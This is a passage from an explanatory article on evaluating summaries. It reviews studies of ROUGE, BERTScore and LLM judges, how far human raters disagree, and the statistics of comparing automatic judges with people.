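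They first scored each human summary against all the other human summaries of the same document. If human summaries are the standard of quality, they should score well. Their average ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004.

The scores also varied widely between writers. On SummEval, the gap in ROUGE-1 between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring human summary of the same article averaged about 35 points. The gap between systems averaged less than 20 points, and the gap between the four language models was smaller still. Casola and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the human and system summaries were scored against different sets of references. The highlights from the news website probably also widened the human range, because they match the summaries written for the study poorly and scored below nearly every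 system on word-matching metrics. Even so, the choice of human writer can affect a summary's score more than the choice of system.

Variation on single articles might cancel out over a whole dataset, so the researchers also tested rankings of systems. They chose one reference at random for each document, scored every system against the same references and ranked the systems by their average score. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one reverses the other. They also included three more metrics. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the precision of shared word sequences. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. BLEURT is a BERT model trained on human ratings.

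| Average tau with one reference per document | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means that about a quarter of all pairs of systems switch order between two random choices of references. For BERTScore on SummEval, the share is about a tenth. Tau is much coarser on the other two datasets, because four systems form only six pairs and a single swap lowers it from 1 to 0.67. Still, BERTScore's tau of 0.17 on GUMSum is a reason not to assume that it is stable in general.

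Casola and colleagues suspect that rankings on DUC2004 were stable because its summaries are so short. DUC2004 also has many more documents, which probably helped by giving the effects of individual references more chance to cancel out. The four language models' scores were also further apart, so changing the references was probably less likely to reorder them. Their ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 37.4 to 47.7 on DUC2004, compared with 35.9 to 37.5 on SummEval.

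A stable metric can still be wrong. A formula that ignored the references and counted the letters in each summary would produce the same ranking every time. So the researchers also compared the metrics with human ratings. SummEval already included such ratings. For GUMSum, they hired three master's students in computational linguistics to rate the four models' summaries and the five human ones on SummEval's four criteria. The students didn't know who or what had written each summary.

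For individual summaries, the metrics had weak or no correlation with the ratings on both datasets. BERTScore did best on SummEval for every criterion except consistency. *AllSummedUp* (Herserant and Guigue, 2025), a separate comparison of metrics on SummEval, reports that ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.30 with relevance, 0.18 with coherence, 0.14 with consistency and 0.08 with fluency. Correlations were lower still on GUMSum, where every model averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every criterion, which left little variation for the metrics to predict.

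The GUMSum ratings are another reason to doubt that a good summary has to resemble a human one. Claude's summaries averaged 4.75 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, against 4.54 and 4.22 for the human summaries. When the students picked the best summary of each document, they chose Claude's 17% of the time and each human summary 9% of the time on average. If a system writes better summaries than the people who wrote the references, making its summaries more like theirs may make them worse.

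### Do more references help?

The usual remedy is to collect several references for each document. A program can keep the highest of the ROUGE scores, as Lin proposed, or average them. With both the editor's and the deputy's references, Summary A's highest score is 0.75 and its average is 0.53, while B's are 0.64 and 0.49. Taking the maximum suits tasks on which writers legitimately differ, because a summary can score well by resembling any one reference. Averaging favours summaries that have something in common with every reference.

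Taking the maximum also gives less stable rankings than taking the average. On SummEval, Casola and colleagues found that the maximum needs five to ten references per document before rankings are as stable as BERTScore's with one. With the average, ROUGE-L overtakes BERTScore once there are more than three references. More references improved the correlation with human ratings of individual summaries on SummEval, but on GUMSum they had no effect or slightly reduced it.

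In Lin's original tests, extra references also helped in some cases but not others. For 100-word summaries of single articles, using three references instead of one raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgements of systems from 0.76 to 0.80 on the 2001 data. On the 2002 data, the correlation was 0.98 with one reference or two. The largest gains came on summaries of several articles at once, where four references raised the correlation for ROUGE-2 from 0.69 to 0.79 on the 2003 data. For very short summaries, extra references made no difference, which Lin attributes to the large sample of 624 summaries per system. A developer who wants to rank systems, not individual summaries, can therefore sometimes add documents instead of references.

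Lin's high correlations also depend on an unusual kind of human judgement, in which judges scored each summary by how much of a single reference it covered. The results show that ROUGE can approximate the scores people give when they compare a summary with a reference, but not that the reference contained the right facts.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, cite an estimate that a freelance writer needs about 15 minutes per summary, so ten references for each of 100 articles would take 250 hours. The team instead had two language models write the references, and tested them on three sets of human ratings. With BERTScore, the average rank correlation (tau) between the metric's ranking of systems and the human ranking for relevance rose from 0.43 to 0.73 with one model's references and 0.74 with the other's. For coherence, it rose only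 from 0.53 to 0.59 and 0.58, respectively, and on one of the three sets it fell.

Much of this gain probably came from replacing poor references. The originals came with the datasets, and in earlier research people rated such references 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for summaries by language models. These ratings are a good reason to replace website highlights with something better, but they don't show that a model can replace a range of human writers. Casola and colleagues found that summaries by different language models varied far less than summaries by different people, especially in meaning and grammar. Ten model-written references might all mention the vote and the repairs. Adding them would then make the score more stable without giving Summary B any more credit. Models may also score higher when a model from the same series wrote the reference, which is one reason Xu,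 Chen and colleagues used two and averaged the scores.

Extra references also can't help if their writers know things that the system doesn't. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, studied the summaries that doctors write when patients leave hospital. They used a language model to split 200 of these into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier clinical notes. It found support for only 18.8%. The rest may include decisions that the doctor made on the day of discharge, or conclusions that the notes don't spell out. A system that reproduced every supported fact would still miss more than four-fifths of the facts in the references. ROUGE-L and BLEU didn't distinguish these omissions from omissions of supported facts. Both scores followed agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones.

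### What the metrics are still good for

Reference-based metrics remain standard in summarisation research. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. These metrics are attractive partly because they are fast. Herserant and Guigue scored SummEval's 1,600 summaries with ROUGE in 11 seconds, whereas G-Eval, an LLM judge, took one to five hours per criterion, depending on the model behind it. ROUGE also gives the same result every time under the same settings, but researchers don't always report those settings. Herserant and Guigue couldn't reproduce earlier ROUGE results exactly, because the original paper didn't explain how it used SummEval's multiple references.

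The metrics are useful for detecting large differences. In one of Xu, Chen and colleagues' examples, a small model summarised a football match by repeating that the referee "was not aware" of a goal or a decision, and its BERTScore was 41. Another model reported the correct result and scored 70. If a system's score suddenly drops by that much, its developer has probably broken something. ROUGE can also rank systems reasonably well over many documents. At DUC 2005, ROUGE-2 ranked 25 systems in nearly the same order as the modified Pyramid score, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, even though most of the words ROUGE matches in any one summary are not part of a fact that both summaries state.

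For datasets with only one reference per document, Casola and colleagues recommend metrics that use a language model, such as BLEURT, or, if cost is a concern, METEOR. They also suggest evaluating without references, as about two-thirds of the uses of LLM judges in their survey did.

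## Do language-model judges solve the problem?

An LLM judge scores a summary against the original article, so Summary A's score no longer depends on whether the editor or the deputy editor wrote the reference. But the score still depends on how much weight the judge gives each fact, and the judge usually returns one score, whereas Ana, Ben and Carla gave three.

### How a judge produces a score

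A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a judge's rating is one of these tokens. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, built a scoring method on this:

1. The developer describes the task and the criterion, for example relevance on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model expands the description into a list of evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them.
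3. The developer puts the description, the steps, the article and the summary into one prompt. It ends with a form for the model to complete, such as "Relevance:".
4. The program takes the probability of each rating, multiplies it by the rating and adds up the results.

A simpler judge reports whichever rating the model writes. G-Eval's score is a weighted mean:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

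This gives finer scores than whole numbers do, so fewer summaries tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) explain in *Rating Roulette* that the team had GPT-4 answer 20 times to obtain a range of ratings.

Like any mean, the score conceals the distribution behind it:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Half are 1s and half are 5s | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
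| All ratings are equally likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 |

Any reader would find the first summary mediocre, while the second might delight half its readers and annoy the rest. A developer who sees only the score of 3 can't tell them apart.

Keeping the probabilities would not necessarily solve this, because they describe the model's next token and need not match the shares of readers who would give each rating. Suppose a judge gives Summary A a 3 with probability 0.40, a 4 with probability 0.53 and a 5 with probability 0.07. Its score is 3.67, exactly the mean of the three human ratings. But none of the raters gave a 3, and the judge gave no probability at all to Carla's 2. A comparison of means would count this as a perfect result. (Training a judge to predict the spread of human ratings is a separate approach.)

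### How well judges match a consensus

Liu, Iter and colleagues found that LLM judges generally matched human ratings better than earlier metrics did, especially on open-ended and creative tasks. Their judges used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, for which they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 in the spring of 2026.

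The comparison with people covered 1,820 documents, including Chinese web novels, scientific papers and European Union laws. Each document had six summaries, one by a person and one by each of the five models. Without knowing who or what had written the summaries, three crowd workers scored them from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked them from worst to best. Each model then scored and ranked the summaries in the same way.

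Kendall's tau between a judge's order and the order of the average human scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, depending on the judge and the criterion. For individual pairs of summaries, the judges agreed with the majority of raters 71.5% to 84.2% of the time. The highest figure was GPT-5.4's for informativeness and the lowest was Kimi K2.5's for coherence. (The two measures don't line up exactly. Without ties, even a tau of 0.61 would mean agreement on about 80% of pairs. The difference presumably arises because one measure uses average scores and the other uses majority votes, and because of how each treats ties.)

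Part of this agreement could come from the easy task of picking out the human summary, which people usually found more informative and which appears in five of the fifteen possible pairs. A judge that always put it first and ordered the other five at random would agree with people on about two-thirds of pairs at best. But no judge scored below 78.8% on informativeness, so the judges must also have reproduced much of people's ranking of the model-written summaries. This is a strong result for a developer who wants to know which of several summaries most people would find more informative.

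These raters were screened for agreement with an expert, though, so they were not a cross-section of readers. To qualify, a crowd worker had to score 20 samples that an expert had already scored and reach a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert on every criterion. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed. During the study, the researchers sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and excluded raters whose scores drifted too far from everyone else's. The final alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.84.

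These checks remove careless raters, but they can also remove careful raters with unusual priorities. If the expert had shared Ana's interest in the budget, Carla might have failed the test. The study therefore shows that recent judges can reproduce a consensus among people who had to agree in order to take part, but not how the judges would do with readers who disagree.

### Judges that favour their own summaries

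Liu, Iter and colleagues suggested that LLM judges might be biased towards text written by LLMs. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found no such general bias in the judges of 2026. When they left out each model's verdicts on its own summaries, the judges ranked the human summary above any given model's 70% to 95% of the time.

The models favoured their own summaries. For coherence, GPT-5.4's summaries scored 0.02 points below the human ones when its own scores were excluded and 0.13 points above when they were included. Since GPT-5.4 was one of five judges, that 0.15-point shift means it must have scored its own summaries about 0.75 points more favourably than the other four judges did, on a scale that spans four points. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured its own summaries by more than a full point for faithfulness.

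An evaluator can leave out a model's verdicts on itself, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did in their main results. They point out that this doesn't remove any preferences that the models share because of similar training.

### Repeatable scores and correct scores

Many judges pick their rating token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same summary can get a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three downloadable models (Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-32B) as judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings, and used alpha to measure each judge's agreement with itself.

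| Alpha across three runs | Is the summary factually consistent with the article? | Which chatbot handled the conversation better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B was the most consistent of the three models, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. On SummEval's 1-to-5 ratings, Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek model were fairly consistent for coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent for fluency.

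This variation differs from human disagreement, even when the scores are the same. If a judge scored Summary A 2, 4 and 5 in three runs, its scores would match those of Carla, Ben and Ana. But Carla gives a low score because she wants to read about the children, and she would do so again tomorrow, while the judge's 2 might become a 5 for no reason. A closer comparison would be with people who rate the same summary twice, but the benchmarks contain no repeat ratings.

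Running the judge several times helps a little. For factual consistency, the majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than an average single run. Turning off random sampling, so that the judge always gives its most probable answer, left accuracy 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of an average run. Haldar and Hockenmaier count this as a loss, although it was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

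A judge can also make the same mistake every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of 300 answers to questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times.

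| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 28 points | 19 points |
| Average overrating | 23 points | 10 points |

The human raters disagreed too little to explain these errors. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The length of the answers also explained little of the mismatch between the judges' scores and the human scores. The judges were bad at parts of the task. LLaMA-3-8B's scores for mathematics had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human scores, compared with 0.59 for factual questions.

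The two judges also agreed more with each other (0.53) than either did with people. A developer who used one to check the other would have been reassured, even though both gave marks that were far too high.

Both studies show that a developer should test for repeatability and accuracy separately. But they used models much weaker than today's best, so their error rates are poor estimates for current frontier models.

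### What happens when people disagree

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tested a judge on cases with different levels of human agreement. They hired professional writers to compose conversations, such as one where a customer asks for help with a printer. They then removed one turn at a time and had language models write a replacement. Five people compared each replacement with the original turn and rated, among other things, how similar the content was. For each case, the researchers checked whether the judge gave the most common human answer.

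| Agreement among the raters | Raters who gave the most common answer | Judge, scale from 1 to 5 | Judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of five agreed | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four agreed | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five agreed | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The judge's accuracy fell as human agreement fell, but some of this decline is inevitable. If only two raters out of five chose the winning answer, the other three would also have failed the test. On the 1-to-5 scale, the judge was 13 percentage points behind the individual raters when they disagreed most, and 37 points behind when they were unanimous. This comparison favors the raters, because their votes decided the winning answer. But disagreement can't explain why the judge missed more than a third of the unanimous answers. Matching a rating exactly on a five-point scale is hard, though, and the yes-or-no version was much easier.

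A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would mix these two problems. The judge made mistakes in unanimous cases that a better model might avoid, but in divided cases even a perfect judge would disagree with many raters, because it can give only one answer. Subasic and colleagues describe the judge only as "a separate LLM", so it is hard to say how a current model would compare.

If judges at least disagreed with one another about the same summaries that people disagree about, a developer could run several judges and use their disagreement as a sign that people would disagree too. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this idea on SummEval's 1,600 summaries by comparing the dataset's eight human raters with 17 downloadable models. The models have 0.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

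Cong and colleagues used a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing. The basic model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Their version predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and the difficulty of moving up from each point on the scale to the next. The average absolute difference between the predicted and actual ratings shows how hard a summary was to judge on that criterion.

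Suppose the model predicts that Ana will give Summary A 4.0, Ben 3.8 and Carla 3.6. They actually gave it 5, 4 and 2, so the differences are 1.0, 0.2 and 1.6, and the average is 0.93. If Carla were merely a strict rater, the model would have predicted her low score and the difference would be small. The average difference therefore measures disagreement that strictness can't explain.

The language-model judges and the human raters agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37. They barely agreed about which were difficult to judge, with a correlation of only 0.09 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. Using only the three experts and the seven largest judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

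Averages over a handful of ratings are noisy, which weakens any correlation, so the true overlap may be larger. But the judges and people also struggled with different criteria. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if it was above the median for its group. Factual consistency was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%. The two groups differed little on relevance and fluency.

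The number of digits and negations in the texts helped predict which consistency cases were hard for the judges but easy for people. This suggests that the judges had trouble checking details, though the predictions were only modestly better than chance. Cong and colleagues propose sending such cases to a person or a stronger model.

Disagreement within the panel of these judges did not predict disagreement among people well. A panel might flag Summary A because of the "$4 million" and "six to five", which Ana and Carla would both accept, but miss their dispute about the children.

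### Matching one reader's needs

In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation should measure whether a summary meets a particular reader's needs. A vaccine researcher may want the methods and statistics of a new study, while a family doctor may want to know what to tell patients.

They first tested whether metrics detect changes in a summary's content or intended audience. They took 50 documents from each of four collections of scientific papers and altered their summaries in five ways. The LLM judges were Llama-3.3-70B and Prometheus-7B, a small model designed for evaluation. The table gives the rank correlation between the degree of alteration and the score, which for the judges is their overall rating. A value of 1 means the score rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step.

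| Alteration | The score should | Llama-3.3-70B | Prometheus-7B | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up to five sentences from other documents | Fall | −0.14 | −0.37 | −1.00 |
| Build up the summary one sentence at a time | Rise | 0.58 | −0.04 | −0.63 |
| Lengthen it without adding information | Stay the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Shorten it without losing information | Stay the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
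| Rewrite it for a different audience | Fall | 0.32 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

A metric passed a test if its correlation was at least 0.4 in the right direction, or no more than 0.2 in either direction when the score should have stayed the same. Llama's overall rating passed one test and Prometheus's passed none. In the clearest failure, both judges tended to rate the summary as more informative as more irrelevant sentences were added (correlations of 0.85 and 0.75).

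Some of the other failures are less convincing. Every correlation in the two length tests is 1, −1, 0 or missing, as one would expect if the researchers compared only two versions of each summary. With two versions, even a tiny rise in the score gives a correlation of 1. By the researchers' second measure, which allows changes of up to 5%, Llama's ratings were stable on two of six criteria when the summary grew longer and on four of six when it grew shorter.

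In the audience test, the researchers rewrote the summaries for undergraduates, journalists and experts. These audiences have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect the score to fall steadily from one to the next. ROUGE's result in the sentence-by-sentence test is puzzling, because the score should have risen to a perfect 1 if the program compared each fragment with the complete original summary.

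The second part of the study involved real readers. The 20 volunteers, recruited through professional networks, included researchers, nurses and undergraduates. Each described their background and asked up to eight questions that they needed answered for their own work. For each question, the system found ten abstracts of scientific papers, and Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote two summaries, one that took the reader's background into account and one that didn't. The reader chose the better summary in each of two pairs and then compared the winners, with the option of rejecting both. This produced 420 comparisons from 140 questions.

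Only the person who asked the question judged the answers. Cachola and colleagues chose not to measure agreement between readers because they expected people with different backgrounds to prefer different summaries.

The readers' backgrounds seem to have mattered. When DeepSeek had written both summaries, the researchers estimated that readers would prefer the personalised one about 65% of the time, with a margin of error from 50% to 77%. However, the metrics barely predicted the readers' choices. Alpha between the readers and the judges ranged from −0.18 to 0.05 for Llama and from −0.15 to 0.16 for Prometheus, where 0 means chance-level agreement. For traditional metrics, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.17.

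Telling the judges about the reader's background didn't help. In one version, the judge worked out what that reader would need to know and checked how much of it the summary covered. In another, it checked how much of the summary was relevant to that reader. Alpha was between −0.15 and −0.09 for both.

Twenty readers are too few to represent the public, and their 420 choices were not independent of one another. Even if they had been, the margin of error on alpha would be about ±0.1, so the study can't establish which of these metrics is best. But the sample was probably large enough to detect a judge that agreed well with the readers, say with an alpha of 0.5.

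The choice of judges is a more serious limitation. Both judges are much weaker than the 2026 models that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested. Llama-3.3-70B also wrote half of the summaries, and readers preferred DeepSeek's in 73% of the first-round contests between the two. If Llama favoured its own summaries, that could explain why most of its results were below chance. ROUGE was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the ten papers' titles as its reference.

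The two studies also tested different abilities. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues showed that frontier models can predict which summary a screened group will prefer, while Cachola and colleagues showed that two older models couldn't predict which summary one person would find useful. A model that can do the first may not be able to do the second, and neither study measured how well a frontier model predicts an individual's choice.

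### Can checklists make judges more reliable?

One proposed remedy is to replace a broad criterion with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. *CheckEval*, an early example from 2024, scores a summary by the share of questions that the judge answers yes. "Does the summary give the cost of repairs?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the summary relevant?"

Even with a checklist, the result still depends on which questions the developer chooses. Suppose a checklist for the swimming-pool article asks whether the summary mentions the closure, the vote, the cost, the petition and the children. Summaries A and B each score three out of five. If the developer drops the question about the petition, A scores three out of four and B two out of four. Ana and Carla could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the petition belongs on the list, because that depends on what they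 think readers need.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested how much checklists improve agreement with human ratings. GPT-4o wrote almost 23,000 checklist questions using six methods. GPT-4o and seven smaller models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then judged responses to a range of instructions, not only requests for summaries. The judges chose the better of two responses in one dataset and scored single responses from 1 to 5 in another.

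The researchers compared three policies: no checklist, a checklist for every case, and a checklist only where the judge had given inconsistent answers over ten runs. When choosing between two responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, and the selective policy brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. The selective policy brought no significant improvement when judges scored single responses. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge.

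The level of agreement among human raters may help explain the difference. In the dataset of pairs, people agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In the other dataset, the correlation between raters was only 0.35 for the easier instructions and 0.52 for the harder ones. A checklist can't bring a judge much closer to raters who disagree this much. But the two datasets also differed in format and content, so the study can't isolate the effect of human agreement.

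Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many of the questions that did little to improve agreement with the human scores closely resembled questions people had written for the same task. The researchers suggest that the raters may have applied their criteria inconsistently. Another possibility is that the raters accepted all the criteria but weighted them differently, much as Ana and Carla might both want a summary to mention the cost and the children but disagree about which it could leave out.

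## Why can a metric seem as reliable as a person?

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. For example, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, reports a correlation of 0.78 between the average score of three LLM judges and the average score of three people, compared with about 0.71 between one person and another. The comparison is uneven because the first figure uses averages and the second uses individuals, so it doesn't establish that the judges are at least as reliable as a person. This kind of comparison favours the machine more as people disagree more.

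### What the correlation measures

Researchers can compare a metric with human raters at two levels. To test how well the metric ranks systems, they average each system's scores over all documents and correlate the metric's averages with the human ones, as *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes. To test how well it scores single texts, they correlate the scores text by text. The system-level correlation is usually higher because averaging removes much of the noise. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and LLM ratings of single responses had correlations from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, but agreed substantially better on the averages for each of the 25 models. A developer choosing between two summaries of the same article needs the text-level correlation.

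A few very bad systems can also raise the correlation, because any metric can rank them low. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a study in which people and an LLM ranked 75 search systems. Removing the bottom 15 systems lowered Kendall's tau between the two rankings from 0.89 to 0.84.

No metric can reach a perfect correlation, because the human averages are estimates. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used resampling to estimate how often different evaluators would pick the wrong system from a pair in SummEval. An ideal evaluator that always picked the better system would still appear wrong on 4.5% of pairs. A repeat of the human evaluation would be wrong on 6.7%, and ROUGE on 29.6%. In machine translation, where metrics work better, some were more accurate than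 human evaluation when there were few human ratings or the two systems were very close in quality. An average of a few human ratings is unbiased but varies so much that a biased metric with steadier scores can be more accurate.

For single texts, the choice of statistic matters more. Spearman's rho correlates the ranks of the scores, while Kendall's tau compares the order of pairs. Both work best with few ties, and a five-point scale produces many. Even if raters spread 100 summaries evenly over the five scores, 950 of the 4,950 pairs would be tied.

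Spearman's rho gives tied summaries the average of their ranks, so scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1 become ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Versions of tau differ in how they treat ties, but *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that none of the existing ones gave credit for predicting a tie correctly. In its example, one metric misjudges one pair out of 15 and another misjudges six, yet tau rates the first about the same as the second or worse. A newer measure counts correct ties, but *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) objects that it still ignores the size of differences. Wrongly ranking Summary A above B, when their mean scores differ by a third of a point, would lower a metric's score as much as ranking the very bad third summary above B.

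### When a coin agrees better than a person

Suppose Ana and Carla judge only whether Summary A contains the most important information. Ana answers yes and Carla answers no, so they agree 0% of the time. A program that answers either yes or no agrees with exactly one of them, so its average agreement with people is 50%, even if it chooses its answer by coin flip.

The same happens in a larger set of 100 summaries:

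| Summaries on which Ana and Carla disagree | Agreement between Ana and Carla | Average agreement of a coin with one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 20% | 50% |

The coin is equally useless in every row. It looks better than a person in the last row only because Ana and Carla agree so rarely.

Correcting for chance limits this effect. If yes and no are equally common, two people answering at random would agree half the time, so the coin can score higher than Ana and Carla only if they agree less often than that. This is unusual in a whole dataset but normal in a subset that a researcher has selected for disagreement.

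In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that real automatic judges also seem to outperform people on such subsets, and then reproduced the effect with random labels.

### Sorting items by human agreement

Elangovan and colleagues used four main datasets. SNLI and MNLI are classification datasets of about 10,000 items each, in which five people per item judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. They also used SummEval's three expert ratings of each summary, and the MT-Bench cases in which at least three people had chosen between two chatbots' conversations.

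The researchers ran Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B as judges, 20 times per item, and took the most common label or the median score. They also used existing verdicts from G-Eval and GPT-4. They did not tune the prompts, and these models are now old, so the results are more useful as a lesson in analysis than as a measure of current judges.

The researchers grouped the items by how many people had chosen the majority label. These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one of MNLI's two halves:

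| Raters who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between majority and Sonnet | People who matched the majority | Sonnet matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |
| Five out of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| Four out of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| Three out of five | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |

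Over all items, Sonnet's alpha was slightly higher than the people's. It was much lower on unanimous items and much higher on the most contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that judges seem to match the human majority largely because so many items have uncertain labels. Some of the judges' errors on unanimous items were plain mistakes. For example, all five people agreed that a sentence about three women walking past a building implied that three women were travelling on foot, but Llama answered that it was impossible to tell.

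The pattern was similar on SummEval. The most contested group consists of summaries that received three different scores, as A and B did from Ana, Ben and Carla. The table compares Mistral's median score with the experts' median:

| Alpha on SummEval | Coherence, people | Coherence, Mistral | Relevance, people | Relevance, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
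| Three identical scores | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Three different scores | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.32 |

For coherence, Mistral's alpha was lower on the unanimous summaries than on the contested ones, but its Spearman correlation was slightly higher, at 0.62 against 0.57. This is probably because Mistral almost never gave a 5. The experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of summaries, and people agree most at the ends of the scale. Giving a 4 where everyone else gave a 5 lowers alpha, but it does not lower a rank correlation if the order is right. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from how Mistral uses the scale, which is easier to correct than an inability to recognise a coherent summary.

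Even the method of combining ratings can change the result. On summaries whose relevance all three experts had scored identically, Claude 3 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation with the experts' scores of 0.49 when the researchers used medians and 0.60 when they used means. Three identical human scores have the same median and mean, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers combined the judge's 20 scores per summary.

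The MT-Bench groups were small, but they show another problem with alpha, which can be lower where agreement is higher. In 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, the human raters were unanimous. GPT-4 agreed with them on 85%, yet alpha was −0.05. The raters had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of these comparisons, so a judge that always chose GPT-3.5 would have agreed with them more often than GPT-4 did. In 18 comparisons on which the raters disagreed, GPT-4 agreed with the majority on only 67%, but alpha rose to 0.36.

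### Adding one more person

People agree perfectly on unanimous items because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement. The low human figures at the other end of the table also follow from the selection. When five people split four to one, four of the ten possible pairs of people disagree. If the three labels are equally common, two-thirds of pairs would disagree by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.667 = 0.40. The reported figure was 0.39 on SNLI and on both halves of MNLI. The human alphas within each group therefore reflect how the researchers sorted the items and are almost no evidence of how reliable the people were.

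The human alpha also measures how well individuals agree with one another, while the machine alpha measures how well Sonnet agrees with a majority. The percentages in the MNLI table give a fairer comparison because they measure both people and Sonnet against the majority. On contested items, Sonnet's large advantage then shrinks to one percentage point. This comparison still favours the people, because their own votes helped to form the majority.

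A fair test needs another person whose rating was not used to select the items or form the majority. Elangovan and colleagues compared the judges with "another human annotator", but they took this person from the same group of raters. On unanimous items, that person must have given the majority label, so the comparison cannot show how well a new person would do. It is more informative on contested items, where the judges mostly agreed less with the single rater than with the median. For summaries given three different relevance scores, Mistral's alpha was 0.32 against the median but 0.16 against the single rater, so some of its apparent advantage came from comparing it with a combined score.

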